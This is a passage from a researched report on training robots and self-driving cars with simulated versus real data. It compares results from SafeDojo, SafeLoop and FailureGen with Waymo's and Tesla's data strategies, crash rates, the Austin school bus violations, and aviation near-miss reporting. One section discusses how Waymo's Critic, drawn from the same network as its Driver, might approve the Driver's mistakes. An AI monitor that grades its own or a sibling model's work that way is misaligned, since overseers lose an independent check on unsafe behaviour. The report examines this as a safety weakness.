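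where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ falls as the policy earns more reward in simulation, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$ falls as it predicts the real teleoperators' actions better, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull.

| Training method | Real success, OpenVLA | Real success, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Copying real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
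| The same, then practice in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 24 and 20 percentage points are the differences between the last two rows, so they measure the advantage of simulated practice over simulated examples. The gains over real demonstrations alone are 55 and 39 points. For π0.5, about two thirds of the 20-point gain came from one task, opening the drawer, where success rose from 2 to 13 of 20 runs. The team tested one trained policy per condition, so retraining might give somewhat different figures.

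Some of the results support Levine. Without real data in either stage, π0.5 put the object in the bowl in 6.3% of real runs, compared with 81.3% for the full method. With randomized simulator textures and backgrounds in place of the real data, it succeeded in 10.9%. Simulated demonstrations also helped π0.5, the stronger model, less than they helped the weaker one. On the bowl task, π0.5 scored 69% with real and simulated demonstrations and 72% with real ones alone. This fits Levine's argument, but two models are too few to show a trend, and π0.5 was already fairly good at the task.

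The simulator was not designed to look realistic. Its objects, materials and lighting differed from those in the laboratory, so either model could presumably have told the two settings apart, yet both still improved by practising in it. The team also tried using the simulator only to produce better examples, by recording an already trained policy opening the simulated drawer many times and training π0.5 to copy the recordings. π0.5 then succeeded in 20% of real-world attempts, compared with 65% when it did its own practice in the simulator.

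Simulation also saved some labour. On the drawer task, the full method did better with 20 real demonstrations than plain copying did with 200. Recording 200 demonstrations took about two working days. Building the simulator, which all four tasks shared, took about one day, and the computers then ran unattended for 11 hours. The full method therefore took roughly 1.2 days of human work for one task instead of 2, and would take 1.8 days instead of 8 for four tasks that each took as long to record.

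Shi and colleagues measured task success, not safety, and the reward in simulation had no penalty for collisions. The simulator also handles only rigid objects, so it can't simulate tea. Their experiment is good evidence that practice in simulation can improve a real robot's performance, and a developer could add a safety penalty to that practice. But the experiment did not test whether caution learned in simulation would also transfer to a real robot.

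### From a logged event to a simulator and back

Li and colleagues start from recorded events instead of building scenes from nothing. Their system, World Engine, works in a loop:

1. Engineers search driving logs for situations that the current policy handles badly.
2. A program rebuilds each one from the car's recordings by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs. It can then show the scene from positions the car never occupied.
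3. A world model of traffic behaviour varies what the other road users do, for example by making a car cut in more sharply.
4. The policy practises in these variations by reinforcement learning.

The improved policy then goes back into the car, whose logs can supply the next failures.

The team first tested World Engine on nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving. Training on more ordinary driving soon stopped improving performance much in rare, dangerous situations. World Engine improved a policy trained on 50,000 scenes by about as much as training on 14 times as much ordinary data would have. These results support the team's claim about dilution, at least for driving.

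They then improved a Huawei production system that had already learned from over 80,000 hours of real driving. In a test of more than 10,000 simulated scenarios, collisions fell by up to 45.5%. The car also drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a disengagement. The road test is weak evidence because, by the formula for failure-free miles, it shows only that disengagements probably happen less than once every 67 kilometres. Safety drivers corrected the human trainees in Las Vegas about once every 78 kilometres, and a driver corrected at that rate would have about an 8% chance of driving 200 kilometres without a correction. The evidence for fewer collisions therefore comes from simulation, the same kind of environment used to improve the system.

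The loop reduces one weakness of simulation, because a fleet can add hazards that no designer thought of. If a child pulls the tea-bag string in one home, engineers could rebuild that scene and vary it before it happens in another, though this wouldn't protect the first child. Reconstruction is also harder in a living room than on a road. Gaussian splatting copies how things look, which is most of what a car needs to avoid hitting them, but it doesn't record the physical properties a home robot has to deal with, such as the weight of the mug or how the tea flows.

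### Practising inside a learned simulator

World models, which learn from recordings, could avoid some of this engineering. Waymo uses one to generate driving scenes. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one to teach a robot arm to avoid obstacles, with the same kind of adjustable penalty for harm as SafeVLA.

The world model is a video generator that the team trained further on simulated robot runs. Given the current view and the robot's next eight movements, it produces the next eight frames. The policy proposes 16 ways of doing the task from the same starting point, and the world model plays out each of them. One network then rates how successful each imagined run looks, and another estimates the chance of contact with an obstacle at every step. The score for run $i$ is

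$$A_i=A_i^{r}-\eta A_i^{c}$$

where $A_i^{r}$ is how far the run is above the group's average for success, $A_i^{c}$ is how far it is above the average for contact, both in standard deviations, and $\eta$ is the price of harm. Training makes runs with high scores more likely.

In practice the penalty weight hardly had time to adjust, because training used only 20 to 100 updates, so the designer still has to choose a good starting value. On one simulated task, the share of runs that succeeded without touching the obstacle was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

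The team then tested the policies on physical arms, with a box in the robot's way. The tests covered five tasks, including putting bread in a toaster, with ten runs of each. WoVR, listed in the table, also trains in a world model but does not penalise contact.

| Policy | Finished the task | Finished without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Copying collision-free demonstrations | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
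| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| WoVR | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| *SafeDojo* | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The comparison with WoVR is the most informative. Both robots usually finished the task, but WoVR's touched the box in 22 of its 33 completed runs, while *SafeDojo*'s touched it in 3 of 38. This is fairly strong evidence that a cost learned from imagined contact can change how a real robot behaves.

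*SafeDojo* did better than SafeVLA mainly because it finished more often, since SafeVLA touched the box in only 2 of its 20 completed runs. The same is true in simulation, where *SafeDojo* had a collision in 27% of runs and SafeVLA in 29%, averaged over the 16 training tasks. With the obstacles in new positions, the two had almost the same rate of safe success. The table leaves out contacts in runs the robot didn't finish.

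For the physical robots, the team collected 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe data, so all of the policy's training data on collisions came from simulation. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to avoid staging accidents. However, the cost function, like SafeVLA's, doesn't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

### Can a world model trained on successes predict harm?

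A world model learns to predict what usually happens next. If the gripper held the mug in every recording, the model is unlikely to predict a slip, even when the grip is bad. Reinforcement learning would make this worse, because it trains the policy to maximize its score in the model's simulation, where a bad grip that never slips would not lower the score.

Suppose the model predicts only one in five of the spills that would happen with real tea. A policy trained to a limit of one spill in 500 imagined trips could then spill on one in 100 real trips while appearing to meet the limit.

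The *SafeDojo* team trained its world model on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks. Half of the runs contained a collision, so the paper doesn't test how serious the problem of unbalanced data is. Such a balance is easy to arrange in a simulator, but Open X-Embodiment and DROID, the large collections of real recordings, are far less balanced. The team warns that even with balanced data, errors build up as the model predicts further ahead from its own output.

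*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) aims to generate more failure videos from the few real failures a developer has. The NVIDIA researchers started with 80 recordings of a two-armed robot moving reels of electronic parts. Of these recordings, 35 contained a missed pickup, a slip or a drop. They trained a world model on both successes and failures, then had it apply the robot's motion from a failed run (the "donor") to the opening scene of a successful run (the "host"). In one example, the donor robot drops a reel outside the bin. The host robot kept hold of its blue reel in the real recording, but it drops the reel on the table in the generated video.

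The transferred motion doesn't always cause the same failure, so an automatic labeller and human reviewers checked what each video showed. From 108 attempts, the team selected 75 clips of failures, six of which showed a different failure from the one intended.

They used the clips to train a failure detector and tested it on a separate session of real recordings:

| Training data | Failures detected | Failure-free runs with a false alarm |
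|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real recordings and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

Average precision rose from 0.41 to 0.51. Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and the gain was small, at five extra detections in one session. They tested a detector rather than a policy, and the failure it detected, a dropped reel, does not endanger people. Still, the generated failures improved the detector's performance on real ones, so the world model probably did not get them badly wrong.

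The method can place a known failure in a new room, but it can't produce new failures. To show a dropped mug beside a running child, the model would also have to predict how the tea splashes and what the child does, and reviewers could remove only the predictions that look wrong. Santhosh and colleagues mention MiraBench, which tests world models for "optimism bias" and other faults. A developer could run a similar check by giving the model the robot's commands from real accidents kept out of training and counting how often it predicts the accident. For home robots, this check would still require real accidents, though far fewer than training would.

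### Real images, simulated decisions

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between simulated and real data. It leaves the robot's VLA unchanged and adds two smaller programs, a risk predictor and a "decider". The risk predictor uses the camera images, the robot's position and its next planned action to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it will come. It makes separate estimates for the robot's body (a collision, a jam or uncontrolled motion) and for objects (a drop or a knocked-over item). About once a second, the decider uses these estimates to choose whether to carry on, save the current position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position. After a retreat, the VLA tries again and may take a different path, because it generates its movements partly at random.

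The team trained the decider in simulation, where it could cause as many hazards as training required. Its inputs are a few numbers about risk and the joint positions, not images, so the visual differences between simulated and real cups don't affect it. The risk predictor does use images, so the team trained it further on labelled real ones. They then transferred the decider unchanged to a physical robot.

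*SafeLoop* tested three tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer) with 25 runs each. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and the robot succeeded about as often as before. In simulation, the retreat itself mattered. Without protection, 20.8% of runs with π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, had a body hazard. Having the VLA choose a new action on the spot reduced this to 16.6%, and *SafeLoop* reduced it to 5.2%.

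This is some of the best evidence that the two sources can complement each other on a physical robot, because the test measured hazards as well as success. It doesn't show how much each source contributed, because the hardware test had no version without the real images and no version with a decider trained on real mistakes. Lou and colleagues also expect each new type of hazard, such as a tea-bag string, to need its own recorded and labelled examples.

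The method works better for hazards involving cups than for those involving children, because decisions are one second apart and a child running at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres in that time. Moving the arm back to where it was a few seconds earlier is safe only if nobody has stepped into that space, and it can't undo a spill.

### The missing experiment

None of these teams compared the two sources at equal cost. Shi and colleagues varied the amount of real data but measured only success. The *SafeDojo* and *SafeLoop* teams counted unsafe contact or hazards on real robots but didn't test what the same money would have achieved if spent on human takeovers.

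The experiment would be feasible in a laboratory. The robot would carry cold coloured water through furnished rooms while a child-sized dummy moved on a rail. Every policy would start from the same VLA and the same 50 careful real demonstrations, because simulation without any real data transferred so badly for Shi and colleagues. The team would then form four groups with equal budgets:

- One spends everything on building a simulator and practising in it with a cost for spills and contact.
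- One spends everything on supervised deliveries and learns from the takeovers.
- One splits the money.
- One buys more ordinary demonstrations, to show what extra data of any kind would do.

At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for a robot and its supervisor, $20,000 buys 500 hours of takeovers, or 6,000 deliveries at twelve an hour. It is less certain how much simulation the same sum buys. Shi and colleagues built their tabletop simulator in a day, whereas I assumed $200,000 for a realistic scene with tea. The team would also have to pay for a simulator before it produced any data, so takeovers may be the better choice on a small budget and simulation on a large one. The team should repeat the comparison at two or three budgets.

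A separate team should also furnish the rooms and include some hazards that it keeps secret, such as a string hanging from the mug. If the experimenters listed every hazard in advance, the simulation group could build them all, and real data would lose its main advantage. The simulation group could inspect photographs of the training rooms, as a real developer might, while the takeover group would have to discover the hazards by running into them. The experimenters would then test both groups in new rooms furnished by the same team.

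The main score would be the share of deliveries in which water or the robot touches the dummy, judged by sensors and by reviewers who don't know which policy they are watching. The team would also count completed deliveries, so that a robot that stands still can't win, and unsafe events during training, which are part of the price of takeovers. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true unsafe shares for two policies, the number of test deliveries each one needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

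$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Unsafe deliveries, worse policy | Unsafe deliveries, better policy | Test deliveries per policy | Hours at twelve an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 17 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 36 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 190 |

Even the easiest of these comparisons needs 200 runs per policy, four times as many as in *SafeDojo*. Each group should also include several trained policies, since a single policy may perform well by chance.

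If Levine is right, the takeover group should do better, and its lead should grow when the team repeats the experiment with a stronger VLA. If Li and colleagues are right, the simulation group should do better on hazards that came up only once or twice in 500 hours of takeovers, because it could practise each one thousands of times.

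## Waymo and Tesla as a comparison of two data strategies

Waymo and Tesla have trained self-driving cars on different mixtures of real and simulated data, a comparison nobody has run on home robots. Waymo gets most of its real data from its own driverless taxis, while Tesla gets most of its from cars that customers drive or supervise. Both companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so their crash records might show which mixture works better.

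### Driverless miles at Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three programs. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic for the Driver to practise in, and the Critic scores the driving. Waymo derives all three from one large neural network.

Part of the training takes place entirely in the Simulator, where the Driver learns by reinforcement learning. The rest starts on the road:

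1. The Critic searches the logs of driverless trips for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for those moments, and the Driver trains on it.
3. The Simulator tests the new Driver, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version if it passes a safety review.

The second step resembles the method of Ren and colleagues, who generated earlier versions of drivers' corrections. But a driverless taxi has no driver to mark a mistake by taking over, so Waymo depends much more on the Critic to find it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks millions of road miles a week, plus tens of billions of simulated ones, for danger and for illegal or uncomfortable driving.

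Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage is now far larger. By October 2026, Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million miles.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind network that generates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 learned from a large, varied set of videos, Waymo's version can generate scenes its fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar readings (distances measured by laser) along with camera images. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, moving other vehicles or sending the car along a different route.

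The world model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. In principle, this could turn videos of other people's accidents into practice scenes. Waymo's announcement shows examples but doesn't measure how closely the generated scenes match real ones. Engineers also have to think of a rare scene, such as an encounter with an elephant, before they can request it.

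### Customer cars at Tesla

Tesla's cars record more driving than the company could store, so it has to select what to keep. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) lists several ways to do this. Fixed triggers select some clips, and small neural networks that detect particular kinds of scene select others. Tesla also compares its model's predictions with what happened, which can include what a human driver did. A large difference suggests that the clip contains something the model hasn't learned.

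Such a comparison can provide a safety training signal without a takeover, even when the customer is driving by hand. But like a takeover, it doesn't show whether the difference was due to danger or to the customer's preference.

Elluswamy, who leads the AI team at Tesla, argues that Tesla couldn't easily stage many of these events because every vehicle would need the right position and speed. Tesla uses the clips to train one end-to-end network that turns camera images and other sensor data into steering and acceleration. Because the input is so large, the network could learn accidental associations, such as braking whenever branches shake. He considers the fleet's many varied examples the main protection against this.

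Tesla's simulator is also a world model, and it generates images for all eight of the car's cameras. Elluswamy says Tesla can train it on any driving, good or bad, because it has to learn the consequences of actions, not which actions to choose.

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, June 2026) shows how Tesla can reuse a driver's takeover in its simulator. In one example, a Tesla passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. When the team replayed the scene with newer software, the simulated car left more room. Engineers can also make a neighbouring car cut in, or train the policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Tesla uses the same method to generate video of Optimus, its humanoid robot, walking through a factory.

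### Who is in control when danger arrives

Both companies therefore use real driving to find problems and simulation to practise or test solutions. They differ mainly in who controlled the car while it gathered the data:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of real data | Its own driverless taxis | Cars driven or supervised by customers |
| Scale | 270 million driverless miles | Over 10 billion miles with its self-driving software, plus manual driving |
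| How it finds useful moments | The Critic, plus feedback from riders and communities | Triggers, small networks, prediction errors and takeovers |
| Simulator output | Camera and lidar data | Video from eight cameras |

If a hazard occurs once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times and Tesla's about 1,000 times. But in many of Tesla's cases, the customer would have taken over before the outcome was clear, whereas Waymo's recordings show what its software did all the way to the end.

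### The crash records

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied driverless Waymo cars in four cities from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Given the random variation in a count of 64, Waymo's true rate could be from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate.

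The advantage varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles in Austin in 2025, or 18 per million miles, all with a safety monitor in the car. The news site Electrek, which did the original analysis, estimated that human drivers crash five times per million miles, including crashes not reported to the police.

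Newer figures come from the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes by the end of September. Of these, 24 involved driverless cars, which had covered nearly 2 million miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* puts Waymo's rate at fewer than six reported crashes per million miles in 2026.

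| Fleet | Crashes counted | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless, 2021–2024 | Those a person would probably report to police | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, same places and years | Comparable crashes | 4.06 |
| Waymo, 2026 | All reported by the company | Under 6 |
| Tesla, monitors aboard, 2025 | All reported by the company | 18 |
| Tesla, driverless, to September 2026 | All reported by the company | About 12 |

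In the 2026 comparison, which is the fairest between the companies, Tesla's rate is about twice Waymo's. Tesla's 24 crashes are consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 18, so the gap is probably real if the mileage is right.

It is less clear whether Tesla is getting better or worse, because its crash counts are too small to establish a trend. Motorhead reports that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, Tesla put its total unsupervised mileage at only 380,000 in July. If both mileage figures are right, the fleet drove about four times as far in the following months as in all the months before, and crashes per mile fell.

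Waymo's reported crash rate has fallen from about 57 per million miles in 2023. Some of this fall may be due to a 2025 federal rule change that raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash.

None of these rates accounts for how hard the cars hit. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that, according to Waymo, the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17, and the child's injuries were minor. The collision still adds one crash to the count, just as a collision at full speed would. Many of Tesla's crashes were also slow. EVwire gives an average speed of 5.9 mph for the company's 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin up to March 2026.

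### Other reasons the crash rates differ

Data is only one of many differences between the two fleets. For each difference, the table gives the direction in which it biases a comparison of their crash rates:

| Difference | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. | Favours Waymo, since better sensing can look like better training. |
| Waymo's cars use detailed maps of their area. | Favours Waymo. |
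| A separate system on Waymo's cars can block a dangerous path. | Favours Waymo. |
| Waymo's project began in 2009, while Tesla's taxi service began in 2025. | Favours Waymo, which has had longer to correct faults. |
| Tesla's taxis have operated mainly in Texas, while Waymo's average covers several cities. | Probably favours Waymo, whose Austin record was its worst relative to human drivers. |
| Tesla's taxis carried safety monitors until it began removing them in January 2026. | Favours Tesla in the 2025 figures, because monitors presumably prevented some crashes. |
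| The IIHS figure leaves out minor crashes, while Tesla's figures include them. | Strongly favours Waymo if we compare 1.28 with 18 or 12. |
| Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, while Tesla gives only occasional totals. | Unknown. If Tesla's true mileage is higher than the published figure, its crash rate is lower. |

Crash definitions have the largest effect that we can estimate. Only 22% of the 736 robotaxi crashes that the IIHS examined were serious enough to count. If the same share applied to Tesla, its 2025 rate would fall from 18 to about 4 per million, almost the same as the human rate in the study. This estimate is rough because the threshold changed in 2025 and Tesla's crashes may have been more or less serious than other companies'. But it shows that claims that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people depend heavily on how many minor human crashes go unreported.

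Waymo's comparison with human drivers is biased in several ways. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers. Crashes at low speeds are less severe. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were also driven without passengers, so fewer people could be injured. Staying off highways probably hurt Waymo in the comparison, because highways usually have fewer crashes per mile. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat than the average.

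### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop when a school bus displays its red lights and stop sign, because children may be crossing. This hazard is common and easy to imagine, yet Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses despite billions of miles of simulated driving.

The public record starts in September 2025, when an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the next month in response to a media report. School Transportation News reports that the Austin school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch illegal passing. By early December, the district knew of 20 cases involving Waymo cars. School Bus Fleet reports that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

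Waymo found a software fault and said it had repaired the affected cars by 17 November, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. But Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses* reports that the district saw the same violation within days of the update. In December, Waymo filed a software recall for 3,067 vehicles. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying the recent fixes were enough.

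On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan while a bus was loading. According to EVMagz, the assistant answered "No" after another car had passed the bus, and the Waymo then passed the bus too. Six vehicles in total passed the bus during that stop. Talk1370 reports another violation by a Waymo on 25 March. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the cause of the violations.

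Waymo's cars presumably recorded all of these events, so the company probably had the data but hadn't labeled it. Automatic triggers that detect collisions or sudden stops would miss a car that drives past a bus without either. The Critic is supposed to catch illegal driving, but the public record doesn't show whether it flagged these cases before the school districts did.

The Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same underlying network, which may be a weakness. If that network misinterprets a school bus's stop sign, the Driver may pass the bus and the Critic may rate that as acceptable. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." There is no public evidence that this happened here, but the cameras on the buses provided a check that was independent of Waymo.

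The repair also shows the limits of testing in simulation. If Waymo followed its usual process, the new software passed its simulated tests before the cars illegally passed real buses again. In the January case, the mistake also involved a person's answer, so testing the driving software alone would have missed part of the problem. Human drivers aren't a reliable standard either, since they committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin's bus cameras recorded that school year. A policy trained to copy them could learn to commit the same violations.

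### Remote drivers at Tesla

Tesla lets remote operators steer, brake and accelerate its robotaxis. Motorhead counts five crashes in which the operator was driving and at fault. In one, a safety monitor asked for help and the operator drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In another, the operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a third, in which the car had stopped on a dead-end road and the operator drove it into a tree stump.

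In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. These cars were stuck but probably safe until the operators took over and crashed them. A policy trained to copy the operators' actions could learn to drive over curbs. If training instead penalized whatever came before the takeover, as RLIF does, the policy could learn not to stop when it was unsure. Tesla may well exclude these recordings from training, but any developer who trains on takeovers has to find and remove such cases.

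The official records make it harder to tell software mistakes from human ones. Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes. For two of them, it mentioned a remote operator only in the written description, not in the field for the driver. Someone who sorted the reports by the coded fields would blame the software for a human mistake.

The five crashes don't show how often remote driving goes wrong. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but these reports contain only collisions. Remote operators may have freed thousands of cars without incident. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. This is consistent with Waymo's remote assistants advising the software instead of driving,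 though the January school bus case shows that their advice can be wrong.

Takeovers also affect Tesla's safety figures for customer cars. Elluswamy says that people who use the self-driving software are twice as safe as those who drive a Tesla manually. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators object that Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if it was active within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If the software steers towards danger and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla counts it as a crash without self-driving. A developer who used the same rule to label training data would lose some of the most useful failures.

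### Waymo's false summit and Tesla's reply

In August 2026, Waymo argued that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit." It said that only miles without a human in the car expose the software to the full consequences of its decisions, and that these miles reveal situations that supervisors or simulators might hide. Waymo didn't name Tesla, but Electrek and other news outlets took the argument as an attack on Tesla.

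The argument has some force, because an early takeover hides what the software would have done. Supervised driving also produces little data on how the software gets out of trouble, because a person usually does it instead. The remote crashes show that getting out of trouble is a hard part of driverless operation.

But Waymo's evidence is its own experience, not a comparison with a company that used the same sensors but the other data strategy. In its earlier years, Waymo also relied on human driving data and on supervised cars. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo because of its head start.

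The school bus case weakens the argument too. If a customer had been supervising those cars, many of the violations might have led to a takeover, which would have given Waymo a label that an empty taxi can't provide and shown exactly where the software went wrong. Supervision wouldn't have caught every violation, though, since the senators' letter refers to former Tesla workers who watched videos of Teslas passing a school bus with its stop sign out.

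Two months before Waymo's post, Elluswamy set out Tesla's position that training one network on varied driving from the whole fleet lets it handle situations that no engineer could write rules for. He said the software could handle narrow mountain roads when Tesla first released it in China, even though it had not trained on any Chinese data. He also showed a driverless Tesla swerving around cyclists who had fallen into its path. These examples show that the approach can work in difficult situations, but Tesla chose the videos, and they don't show how often it fails.

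He also partly answers Waymo's charge that an end-to-end network is a black box. Tesla can have the same network report where objects are or explain a decision in words, which helps engineers find mistakes. This differs from Waymo's separate system for blocking a bad plan while the car is moving. Tesla's cars run copies of the network on two computers that check each other, which protects against a hardware failure but probably not against a mistake both copies learned.

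The strategies are also becoming more alike. Tesla now collects driverless miles, so it can find the kind of failures that Waymo says go unseen in supervised cars. Through Genie 3, Waymo now uses general video that its fleet didn't record.

### Separating data from everything else

Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can combine driverless logs with large-scale simulation and achieve a low crash rate. It doesn't show that this combination caused the low rate, or that training on Tesla's data would have given Waymo's cars a higher one. Tesla's higher crash rate also doesn't show that takeovers and customer clips are poor training data, because the cause could be Tesla's cameras, maps, remote operators or newer service.

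The two failures are more informative than the rates. The school bus violations show that a company's fleet can record a danger repeatedly without the company recognizing it, and that outsiders may notice it first. The crashes under remote control show that a takeover can be the dangerous part of a recording. Both problems would remain if the companies collected more data of the same kind.

To isolate the effect of the data, one company would have to train two versions of its software on different mixtures of data and assign them at random to identical cars in the same cities. Suppose one version had four crashes per million miles and the other had two. By the formula used earlier for test deliveries, each version would need about 12 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 24 million miles in total. According to Electrek, Waymo drives 380,000 miles a day, so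 it could finish in about two months. Tesla would need about 12 times as many driverless miles as it had driven by the end of September.

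## What aviation and industrial near-miss reporting offers robot fleets

Waymo and Tesla learn mainly from their own cars, so a near miss in one fleet seldom helps the other. American airlines had a similar problem in 1974. On 1 December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

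### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken reports since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report mistakes and hazards, including those that harmed nobody. NASA runs the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, pays for it. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA explains that its enforcement powers would have discouraged people from trusting a system it ran itself.

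The FAA also offers reporters limited protection. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
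- She sent the report within ten days of the event, or of when she should have known about it.

Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a continuing hazard, they can send a warning that names no one to whoever can fix it. They may phone the reporter for details. Staff then remove anything that could identify the reporter, return the name slip as proof of reporting, and destroy the original report. Selected reports go into a public database.

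NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month. The total has passed 2.3 million, and analysts have sent over 8,150 warnings, or about one for every 280 reports. After one warning, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews wouldn't mistake an area for part of the taxi route. ASRS reports also contributed considerably to a larger change, the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases such as take-off and landing. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

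### Recorders that flag unusual flights

Many airlines also use flight data monitoring. A recorder stores the aircraft's speed, height, position and control movements, and software later compares them with limits the airline has set. The software might flag a descent that was too fast near the ground. Analysts review the flagged flights, and a go-between whom the pilots trust can ask the crew what happened.

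| | ASRS | Flight data monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what notices the event | A person | Software |
| Flights covered | Those that somebody chose to report | Every flight with a working recorder |
| What it finds best | Misunderstandings, confusing charts, fatigue | Departures from limits set in advance |
| Whether it explains the cause | Often | Rarely |
| Whether it gives a rate | No | Yes, for the events it defines |

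A robot's log is much closer to flight data monitoring. It records measurements continuously but contains no explanation of why anything happened. The developer also has to choose the limits for flagging an event, and home robots lack the decades of operating experience that airlines can draw on.

For the tea delivery, one reasonable limit is the distance the robot needs to stop before the child reaches the mug. Let $v_c$ be the child's speed, $v_r$ the mug's speed, $t_r$ the time the robot takes to react, and $t_s$ the time it takes to stop under steady braking. The software should flag any moment when the gap is smaller than

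$$d_{\min}=v_c\,(t_r+t_s)+v_r\,t_r+\tfrac{1}{2}v_r\,t_s$$

If a child runs at 2 metres per second, a mug moves at 0.5 metres per second, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds and the stopping time is 0.3 seconds, the limit is 1 + 0.1 + 0.075 metres, or about 1.2 metres.

Such limits can miss the events that people are best at reporting. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 may have flown a smooth descent to what they thought was a safe height. Software that checked only speed and rate of descent would then have found nothing wrong. A child who gently pulls the tea-bag string causes no sudden stop or spike in force, but a parent who catches the mug in time knows there was nearly an accident.

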